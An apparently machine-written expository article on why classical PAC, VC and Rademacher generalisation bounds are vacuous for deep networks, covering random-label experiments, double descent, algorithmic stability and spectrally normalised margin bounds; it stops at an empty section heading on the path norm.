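# Why PAC learning bounds do not match how deep networks generalise, and attempts to close the gap with loss-landscape geometry

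## What a generalisation bound says

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's ability to do well on examples it was not trained on. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's expected error on new data, calculated by adding a term for how much freedom the learning procedure had to the model's training error. The classical theorems still hold for large neural networks, but the limits they give can reach an error rate of 1,500%, even though the networks often make few mistakes. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, traces this puzzle back to 1990s papers by Leo Breiman and Peter Bartlett.

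### Networks, losses and errors

The usual setting is supervised learning. An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". The learner gets n pairs, drawn independently from D, and has to produce a function that predicts labels from inputs. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

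The training error (or empirical risk) of a model is its average loss on the n examples it was trained on. Its test error (or population risk) is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. D is unknown, so experimenters estimate the test error on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

A neural network is a function fixed by a long list of numbers, its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and the output becomes the input of the next layer. Training starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent then takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change of the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. (Since the count of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights,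 training lowers a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy loss. The bounds below are about the mistakes.)

The loss landscape treats the training loss as a height above each possible setting of the weights, and training moves the weights downhill. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how sharply the landscape curves in each direction around a point. Some later bounds also compare two probability distributions over weights, P and Q, using the KL divergence of Q from P, which is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the draw is under Q than under P.

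### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the standard definition of successful learning. In its modern form, a class of functions is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose test error is at most ε. The same algorithm must do this for every distribution of inputs, every target function in the class and every choice of the tolerances ε and δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

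The definition allows a small error ε because the sample will usually miss some rare kinds of input, and a small chance of failure δ because the whole sample will occasionally be so unrepresentative that it misleads any learner. In his paper, Valiant used a single parameter h, setting both tolerances to 1/h, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. He also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, whereas generalisation bounds deal only with the number of examples.

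Valiant's illustration is an urn of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Whatever the proportions, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to ensure, with a chance of failure below 1/h, that the types not yet seen make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. But if every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest, so some limit on the possibilities has to come from outside the data.

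### From one model to a finite class

Take a single model h, chosen before anyone looks at the data. On the n training examples its mistakes behave like n independent flips of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h), the test error. Write R̂(h) for the training error. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the training error is too flattering by t or more:

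P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

We cannot simply substitute the trained network for h, as Nagarajan explains. For each model, there is a set of unlucky training sets on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this set is improbable for each model, but doesn't identify the training sets in it. Training picks the model after seeing the data, and nothing so far rules out that it always picks a model for which those data are unlucky. A model that merely memorises its examples is one such case. Similarly, if a thousand people each guess the outcome of ten coin flips, the odds are better than even that somebody gets all ten right by chance.

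The solution is to require training and test error to be close for every model in the class at the same time, a stronger condition called uniform convergence. The guarantee then covers whichever model training produces.

For a finite class H, the proof takes one more step. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). With |H| models, the chance that any of them looks too good by t is therefore at most |H| exp(−2nt²). Set this equal to δ and take logarithms, which gives 2nt² = ln |H| + ln(1/δ). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

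R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring that number only doubles the first term. NYU Tandon's *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022) describes ln |H| as essentially the number of bits needed to single out one model in the class, so the bound compares the length of a model's description with the number of examples.

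*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sharper bound for models with zero training error. If a model's test error exceeds ε, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class with zero training error has test error at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/n, without the square root.

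### Weighting the models in advance

The finite-class bound treats all models alike, and it need not. Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. This is the prior. Now allow each model its own tolerance t(h), chosen so that exp(−2n t(h)²) = P(h)δ. The failure chances add up to at most δ as before, and the same algebra gives, for all h at once,

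R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Learning theorists often call this the Occam bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the prior as a way to divide δ, the total probability of failure one will accept, among the models. Equal shares give the finite-class bound. Unequal shares make the bound tighter for models with larger shares and looser for the rest, and they allow the class to be countably infinite.

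The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, though it will be loose. Wilson (2025) stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the prior need not have generated the true function or played any part in training. However, choosing the prior after looking at the training data would invalidate the bound, because one could then put all the weight on whatever model training produced.

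Any fixed code that writes models as bit strings defines a prior, provided no codeword is the beginning of another. A model with a code of b bits gets prior weight 2^(−b), so ln(1/P(h)) becomes b ln 2. A shorter code therefore gives a smaller bound, and the bound no longer depends on the size of the whole class. The related PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a distribution over network weights.

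### Infinite classes

Even straight-line classifiers form an uncountable class when their weights are real numbers, so the union bound cannot sum over them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class can label a given set of inputs. With two labels, m inputs have only 2^m possible labellings, so this count is finite even for an infinite class. A class shatters a set if it can produce all 2^m labellings. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, even if it cannot shatter every set of that size. Lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. For hyperplanes in d dimensions, it is d + 1.

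The VC dimension often grows with the number of weights, but not always. The classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax) have one adjustable number, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably placed points.

The VC dimension k is useful because it limits how many labellings the class can produce. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, once n exceeds k, the class can produce at most (en/k)^k labellings of n points, which grows like a power of n instead of doubling with every added point. The bound is proved by introducing a second, "ghost" sample of n examples and comparing the error on the two samples. Only the labels on those 2n points then matter, and since there are finitely many possible labellings, the union bound applies again. The resulting limit on the gap is of order √( (k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ). In the two-label setting, a class is learnable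 from a finite number of examples under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a network of p weights whose units output only signs, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order p log p, and concludes that the bound becomes informative only when there are at least about as many examples as weights.

Rademacher complexity measures the same kind of freedom on the actual inputs in the sample instead of the worst possible ones. Each input xᵢ of the n in the sample gets a random label ξᵢ, +1 or −1, by a fair coin flip. The function h in the class that agrees best with these labels has the highest correlation with them, (1/n) Σ ξᵢ h(xᵢ). The class's Rademacher complexity on that sample is the average of this highest correlation over many rounds of flipping. For classifiers with outputs of ±1, the gap is at most this complexity plus 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ). A class that can fit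 every pattern of flips has complexity 1, which makes the bound useless.

### What the guarantee assumes

All these theorems assume that the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which will also produce the new examples. A bound therefore guarantees nothing about a model that is moved to a different hospital or a different decade. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a dataset on coffee quality that contains no cheap coffee, from which it is impossible to learn how good cheap coffee is.

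The classical definition assumes nothing about the distribution D. It requires the bound to hold for every D, which is very useful because nobody knows D, but this requirement also limits how tight the bound can be. In some distributions, the labels are fair coin flips. On those, a class rich enough to memorise any labels will contain a model with a training error of zero and a test error of one half. A bound that depends only on the class and on n therefore cannot guarantee a gap below one half on any distribution, including one of correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs. Experiments with randomly labelled photographs have shown that ordinary image networks are this rich. The argument does not apply to the prior-weighted bound, because that bound can be small for some models in the class and large for others.

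A small gap between training and test error does not mean that the error itself is small. As NYU Tandon points out, linear classifiers applied to highly non-linear data satisfy the bound, but they perform badly in training and about equally badly on new data.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and trains on the 50,000 training examples of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The finite-class bound technically applies. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that every network people train and deploy belongs to a finite class, because a computer stores each weight to finite precision. The weights here have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 222, and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 15.

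Neither an error rate nor the gap can exceed 1, so this bound, though true, gives no information. Such a bound is called vacuous. Changing δ does not help, since ln(1/δ) is only about 3 for δ = 0.05. More data would help, but lowering the bound to 1 would take about 11 million examples, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion.

The other way to shrink the bound is to use a model with a shorter description. The table gives the prior-weighted bound, and its counterpart for models that make no training mistakes, for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

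| Length of the model's description | Limit on the gap | Limit on test error if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000,000 bits (a million 32-bit weights) | 15 | 444 |
| 1,000,000 bits (a million one-bit weights) | 2.6 | 14 |
| 144,000 bits | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 14,400 bits | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 1,440 bits | 0.10 | 0.02 |

To guarantee a gap of 0.1, one would need to describe the trained model in about 1,440 bits (180 bytes, roughly a long sentence of plain text), using a code fixed before training. A network of a million weights is far over that limit even at one bit per weight. However, the bound depends on the shortest description one can find for the trained function, not on the raw list of its weights. Wilson takes the optimistic side and argues that bounds of this old type, with a prior that favours compressible models, already account for most of what people find puzzling in deep learning.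 How short the descriptions of real networks can be made is an empirical question.

### Certifying, predicting and explaining

People want generalisation bounds for different reasons, and much of the disagreement over whether a given bound is good comes from confusing these reasons.

Held-out data are very hard to beat for certifying a particular model, that is, for putting an upper bound on its test error. Because these data played no part in choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, with no union bound. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the test error is at most the held-out error plus 1.2 percentage points, however many weights the network has. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses validation sets to get tight guarantees for deep networks. Bounds computed from the training data are almost always looser, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning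 Dynamics* (2022) acknowledges. As certificates, they make sense mainly where labelled data are too scarce to set any aside.

Predicting which of two models will do better is a separate task, and the size of the bound hardly matters for it. A bound that gives 40 for one network and 60 for another is vacuous for both, but it may still rank them correctly every time. Non-vacuous bounds of 0.2 and 0.3 may rank two networks the wrong way round, because the better model can have the higher upper limit.

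Then there is explanation, which is what most of the theory is after. The held-out bound fails completely at this. All it offers, in Nagarajan's paraphrase, is that the learner does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which means the training set and the training procedure, though he goes on to question this rule later in the same thesis. He would also forgive a bound for being numerically large if it moved as the real gap moves, shrinking with more data and growing with noisier labels. (His own list of reasons has a further entry, the use of a bound as inspiration for better training methods.)

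Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, place a satisfactory theory somewhere between two extremes. The held-out estimate is sharp but depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data, so as a theory it is "essentially silent". An explanation by VC dimension depends on hardly any details and would attribute the success of deep learning simply to fitting the training data. They reject this explanation because it is vacuous at realistic sizes and gets the direction wrong when predicting how the error changes as a network becomes wider or deeper.

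## Measures of a whole model class, and networks that fit random labels

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are properties of a class of functions. For a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of the weights can produce. On a given set of inputs, both measures therefore take the same value for a well-trained network and a useless one with the same architecture.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on photographs of house numbers until it classified every training image correctly. It then classified 97.1% of new images correctly. They retrained it from the same initial weights, but added a term to the loss that favoured wrong answers on a separate set of images. The network again classified every training image correctly, but only 28.2% of new images. A bound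 that covers the whole class must also hold for the second network, so here it cannot put the gap between training and test accuracy below about 72 percentage points.

The number of weights also does not distinguish models that generalise well from those that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights to a linear model with 298,369 weights, whose inputs were pixels and products of pairs of pixels. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the network reached 92% test accuracy and the linear model 49%.

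### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

Most of the networks in this section use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. It also constructs networks with a VC dimension of at least order WL log(W/L), so the general upper bound can barely be improved.

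Their construction hides the desired labels in the binary digits of the weights. The first layer picks out the number that belongs to a given input, and the later layers read off its digits, several at a time, until they reach the right one. More layers can read more digits, which is why depth appears in the formula. (The bound for units that output only signs, of order W log W, has no factor for depth.)

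A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, has about 1.7 million weights. For a two-label version of the task, the explicit form of the upper bound on its VC dimension is about 116 million. That is over 2,000 times the number of training images, so the VC bound on generalisation error is vacuous.

Two arguments might still rescue the classical explanation. First, 116 million is only an upper limit on the VC dimension, and the matching lower limit applies to specially built networks, so an ordinary image network might have a much smaller VC dimension. Second, gradient descent might reach only a small part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as the difference between an architecture's nominal capacity and its effective capacity. If the reachable part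 is simple enough, the classical theory could apply to that part alone.

### Training on random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested effective capacity directly by replacing every training label with a random one and training standard networks in the usual way. The networks fit the random labels, even though there is nothing to learn from such data and one would expect training to fail or at least become much slower.

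They trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and plain fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. They trained the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the learning rate and other settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results with explicit regularisation switched off.

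| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
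| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at the level of guessing. With the true labels, the CIFAR-10 networks all reached 100% training accuracy, and Inception V3 reached 99.53%.

Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images in three ways. They applied the same random shuffle of the pixels to every image, gave each image its own random shuffle, or replaced the pixels with draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the originals. The networks still fitted the training set. The small Inception began to fit the individually shuffled and Gaussian images sooner than it did real images with random labels, probably because real photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

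With random labels, the training loss takes longer to start falling, but then falls quickly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay from 2026, puts the time to reach zero training loss at 1.5 to 3.5 times that for true labels. Networks trained on random labels are therefore still easy to optimise, even though they do not generalise, so easy optimisation cannot explain why networks generalise.

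In a further experiment, each label was wrong with only some probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while their test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At moderate noise, they memorised the wrong labels but still learned the pattern in the right ones, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

### Whether regularisation makes the difference

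Regularisation techniques are additions to training that are meant to keep a model simple. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random units, and data augmentation randomly alters copies of the training images. If these techniques confined the network to a simple part of its model class, a classical bound might apply to that part.

The small Inception reached 89.05% test accuracy with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. Without regularisation on either network, it scored 33 points higher than the plain three-layer network. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where removing it lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, though data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%.

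The regularisers also did not prevent memorisation. With weight decay, the small Inception and the three-layer network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, and Inception V3 with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. This is a weaker claim than saying that regularisation makes little difference, which the 18-point difference on ImageNet would contradict.

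### A small network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of dimension d. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

where a is a list of d weights that all the hidden units share, and each of the n units has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ.

First choose a so that the products ⟨a, x⟩ are different for all n inputs, and number the inputs in increasing order of this product. Then place one threshold just below each product and above the previous one, so that unit j is active only on inputs j through n. Choose w₁ to make the output for the first input correct, then choose w₂ to make the output for the second correct. The choice of w₂ does not change the first output, because the second unit outputs zero on the first input. Continue in the same way until all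 n outputs are correct.

For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 images, d is 2,352, so 102,352 weights are enough. The smallest network in the experiments had nearly twelve times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, but the experiments had already shown that training does find such weights in much more ordinary networks.

### The argument against class-wide measures

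The case against the Rademacher bound goes as follows.

1. The same architecture, with the same training procedure, fits both the true labels and random labels almost perfectly.
2. The experiment amounts to one of the random labellings over which the Rademacher complexity is an average. One is nearly as good as many, because changing a single label changes the best correlation by at most 2/n.
3. The complexity is therefore close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. This holds even if one counts only the functions that training can reach.
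4. The complexity depends on the class and the images, but not on their true labels. The network trained on the true labels therefore gets the same useless limit, although the small Inception's actual gap was only about 14 percentage points.

The definition in the second step uses two labels, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Zhang and colleagues report the same observations on related two-class problems.

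The earlier point about coin-flip labels leads to the same conclusion without Rademacher complexity. The small Inception has a generalisation gap of about 90 points on randomly labelled photographs, so a bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples must also be at least about 90 points on correctly labelled ones.

The random-label result also answers the argument that networks generalise because their effective capacity is small. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would have to stay close to test error, and the networks would have failed to fit the random training labels, but they did fit them. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that someone would soon find the sense in which realistic networks are simple, and says, with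 some admitted exaggeration, that this result ended it.

### Stability of the training procedure

Another classical approach analyses the learning algorithm instead of the model class. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every training set, replacing one example changes the trained model's expected loss on any test example by at most ε, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

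A uniformly stable algorithm has an expected gap of at most ε. If we replace a training example z with another and retrain, the loss on z changes by at most ε. The retrained model was not trained on z, so z now counts as a new example. The losses on training examples and new ones therefore differ by at most ε on average.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that stochastic gradient descent is uniformly stable if it does not run for too long. They imagine two runs that make the same random choices on two training sets with one differing example. The runs are identical until they reach that example. Afterwards the two sets of weights drift apart, at a speed that depends on the step size. For a convex loss (one with no separate valleys), this gives

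ε ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of all step sizes)

where G limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so early differences can grow. However, the runs usually take many steps before they meet the differing example, and if the step size shrinks as c/t at step t, it is already small by then. After T steps, ε is at most of order T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n, where β limits how fast the gradient can change. The number of steps can therefore grow somewhat faster than the number of examples before the guarantee is lost.

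The random-label experiments also apply to uniform stability, which has to hold for every training set, including those with random labels. On those sets, the expected gap between training and test error is about 0.9, so ε must be at least that large. By definition, the same ε applies to training on true labels.

Training finishes sooner on true labels, which lowers the bound, but not by enough to match the difference in the generalisation gap. With everything else fixed, a run 3.5 times shorter lowers the bound by a factor of at most 3.5, while the small Inception's actual gap is over six times smaller on true labels than on random ones. The non-convex theorem also requires a loss that is smooth in the weights, which ReLU networks do not have. Weaker notions of stability do take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues note that they have been difficult to use.

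### Double descent

Enlarging a network can lower its test error even after it is large enough to fit its training set, so the size of the model class does not by itself determine test error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. As the networks grew, test error fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. It peaked at around 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, where the network could only just fit the training set, and then fell again. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent. In most of their experiments, a well-chosen large model beat the best small one.

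The VC bound rises along the whole curve. Because it is only an upper limit, this is consistent with a falling error but cannot explain it. Belkin and colleagues suggest that at the peak the class contains hardly any functions that fit the data, so training produces a very irregular one, whereas a larger class also contains smoother functions that fit.

Recent experiments support the view that the peak depends on which functions one picks from the model class. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Near the peak, individual networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats. They then averaged the predictions of many networks of the same width, sampled by a noisy form of gradient descent that approximates Bayesian inference. The averaged predictions had a loss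 of 2.303 nats, the same as giving all ten classes equal probability, which is the best possible prediction for random labels.

The practical importance of double descent is less clear. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that one should not expect it with early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It is also not specific to deep learning. Wilson, who denies that any of these findings are mysterious, traces it to three decades before the work of Belkin and colleagues and reproduces it in a linear model.

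### Measures of the trained network

A network's ability to fit random labels does not rule out a bound that uses properties of the trained weights, such as their size or the margins they achieve. Such a bound can be small for the network trained on true labels and large for the one trained on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues looked at one candidate, the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), in linear models with at least as many weights as examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, because each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights and only one exact solution is a combination of training inputs. A kernel method based on this solution had a test error of 1.2% on handwritten digits without regularisation.

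However, preprocessing the images with a set of wavelet filters halved the error to 0.6%, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different representations of the images, but it shows that a smaller norm does not always come with a smaller error.

The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model. The prior-weighted bound comes close, but it measures simplicity relative to a code chosen in advance, and they stress that a different code can make any given model's description short or long.

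## Margins and weight norms

A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger margin means the scores would have to change more to make the prediction wrong. Margin bounds compare the margins on the training set with the size of the trained weights.

### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its margin on an example x with label y = ±1 is y⟨w, x⟩. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most M and every input has length at most B.

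The Rademacher complexity of this class is at most MB/√n, and the number of weights does not appear in this bound. For a given set of coin flips ξᵢ, the best w points along Σ ξᵢxᵢ, so the highest correlation is M/n times the length of that sum. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the length is at most B√n on average.

This limits the scores, and a further step is needed to limit mistakes, because a tiny change in a score near zero can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The proof replaces the count of mistakes with the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line, and is 0 for margins of γ or more. Its slope of 1/γ raises the complexity by at most that factor. The ramp loss is never less than the count of mistakes and never more than the count of examples with a margin below γ. For a γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

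test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2MB/(γ√n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the inputs and w have length at most 1, and 99% of 50,000 training examples have a margin of at least 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.01, 0.089 and 0.018, so the test error is at most about 12%, regardless of the input dimension.

### Why the margin needs a scale

Multiplying the last layer of a network by 10 makes every margin ten times larger but changes no predictions. Doubling all the weights of a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies the margins by 1,024. A bound with γ in the denominator and no weight norm in the numerator would shrink towards zero under such rescaling, while the test error stayed the same. Nagarajan points out that such a bound is invalid. The linear bound avoids this problem because M grows with γ.

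Training also changes the scale of a network's weights. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the weights kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off. They also found that raw margins were distributed similarly in networks trained on true and random labels, although only the network trained on true labels generalised.

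### The spectrally normalised bound

For a network, Bartlett and colleagues replace M with a limit on how much the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖σ, is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The first layer, with weight matrix A₁, stretches a difference by at most ‖A₁‖σ. The ReLU units never increase it, the second layer stretches it by at most ‖A₂‖σ, and so on. The product of all the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch any difference. Rescaling a layer changes this product and the margins by the same factor.

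Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + Õ( BR ln(h) / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

Here B is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, h is the largest width of any layer, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. R is the spectral complexity of the network, which for L layers is

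R = ( ∏ ‖Aᵢ‖σ ) × ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The second factor corrects for how many units in each layer have sizeable incoming weights. The norm ‖A‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in a layer. The reference matrices Mᵢ can be anything chosen before seeing the data, such as zero or the initial weights, and the bound is smaller when the network's weights stay close to them.

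Because the theorem covers every γ at once, one can choose γ after training. Raising γ shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as failures. With γ and R fixed, the complexity term falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The proof replaces the infinite set of possible weight matrices in each layer with a finite list, chosen so that every possible matrix has a match on the list that gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs. A small error in one layer passes through all the later layers, and each can multiply it by up to its spectral norm. Keeping the final error small therefore requires finer and longer lists for the early layers. This repeated multiplication produces the product of spectral norms in the bound. The logarithm of the number of networks that can be built from the lists then limits the Rademacher complexity.

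In the AlexNet experiments, dividing the margins by the spectral complexity clearly separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, which had much lower normalised margins. The normalised margins also levelled off during training while the weights kept growing. Weight decay barely changed them, which is consistent with its small effect on test error. However, the normalised margins on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were about as low as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The CIFAR-100 network had a large test error, but it had still learned something, which the bound hardly reflects.

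### Ten layers with modest norms

The table gives BR/(γ√n) for a network with ten layers, 50,000 training examples, inputs of length 1, γ = 1 and reference matrices of zero. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which would make the numbers larger. The third column uses the smallest possible correction factor, about 32, which requires all but one unit in each layer to have zero weights. In the last column, each layer has 500 equally active units, and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is twice its spectral norm. A random matrix of that size would have a ratio of about 11, so a ratio of 2 already assumes a lot of structure.

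| Spectral norm of each layer | Product over ten layers | Complexity term, one active unit per layer | Complexity term, 500 active units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 6.3 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 8.2 | 365 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 145 | 6,476 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 8,351 | 373,000 |

With a spectral norm of 2 and 500 active units, bringing the term down to 1 would take about two trillion examples. This calculation is somewhat unfair because it holds the margin at 1, and larger weights also produce larger margins. But the margins would grow as fast as the product of the norms only if every layer's output lay along the direction the next layer stretches most.

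### Other norms and other proofs

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights. PAC-Bayes theorems bound the average error of such a noisy network, and the bound is smaller the more noise one can add. If the noise moves no score by more than γ/4, the difference between two scores changes by at most γ/2. A training example with margin γ then keeps its label, and the guarantee carries over to the network without noise. For noise Uᵢ in layer i with a spectral norm of at most ‖Aᵢ‖σ/L, the scores move by at most

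eB ( ∏ ‖Aᵢ‖σ ) Σ ‖Uᵢ‖σ / ‖Aᵢ‖σ

where B is now the length of the longest input. The product appears again because noise in one layer passes through the others. The proof is shorter than the layer-by-layer covering, and it ties the margin bound to flatness. However, up to logarithms, the resulting bound is never better than that of Bartlett and colleagues.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with one based on the VC dimension. Even if B times the product of spectral norms is no larger than γ, their bound is tighter only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. Random weight matrices do not meet this condition, so the bound can be tighter only if training gives the matrices some structure, for example by making many units similar to each other.

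An earlier bound that used only Frobenius norms had a complexity term of order 2^L B ∏‖Aᵢ‖F/√n, because its proof peeled off one layer at a time and lost a factor of 2 at each ReLU. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, applied the same peeling to the exponential of the correlation and took the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, which reduces 2^L to √L. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, removed the √L in most cases.

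Golowich and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that depends on neither depth nor width, provided the product of the layers' norms stays bounded. They call this condition "quite restrictive in practice", and the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the bound again grows as 2^L. A 500 by 500 layer has that norm when its typical weight is 0.004, but the usual random initialisation for ReLU networks gives it a norm of about 32. The product over ten layers is then around 10^15 before training starts.

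The product of the layers' weight norms is hard to avoid in bounds of this type. Bartlett and colleagues, and later Golowich and colleagues, proved that the Rademacher complexity of all networks with given norms can be as large as this product. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Nong and Ledent (2026) question how much this matters. They argue that these lower bounds mostly reflect how large a network's outputs can become, and are not very informative about networks with spectral norms near 1 or losses that cannot exceed 1.

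### The path norm

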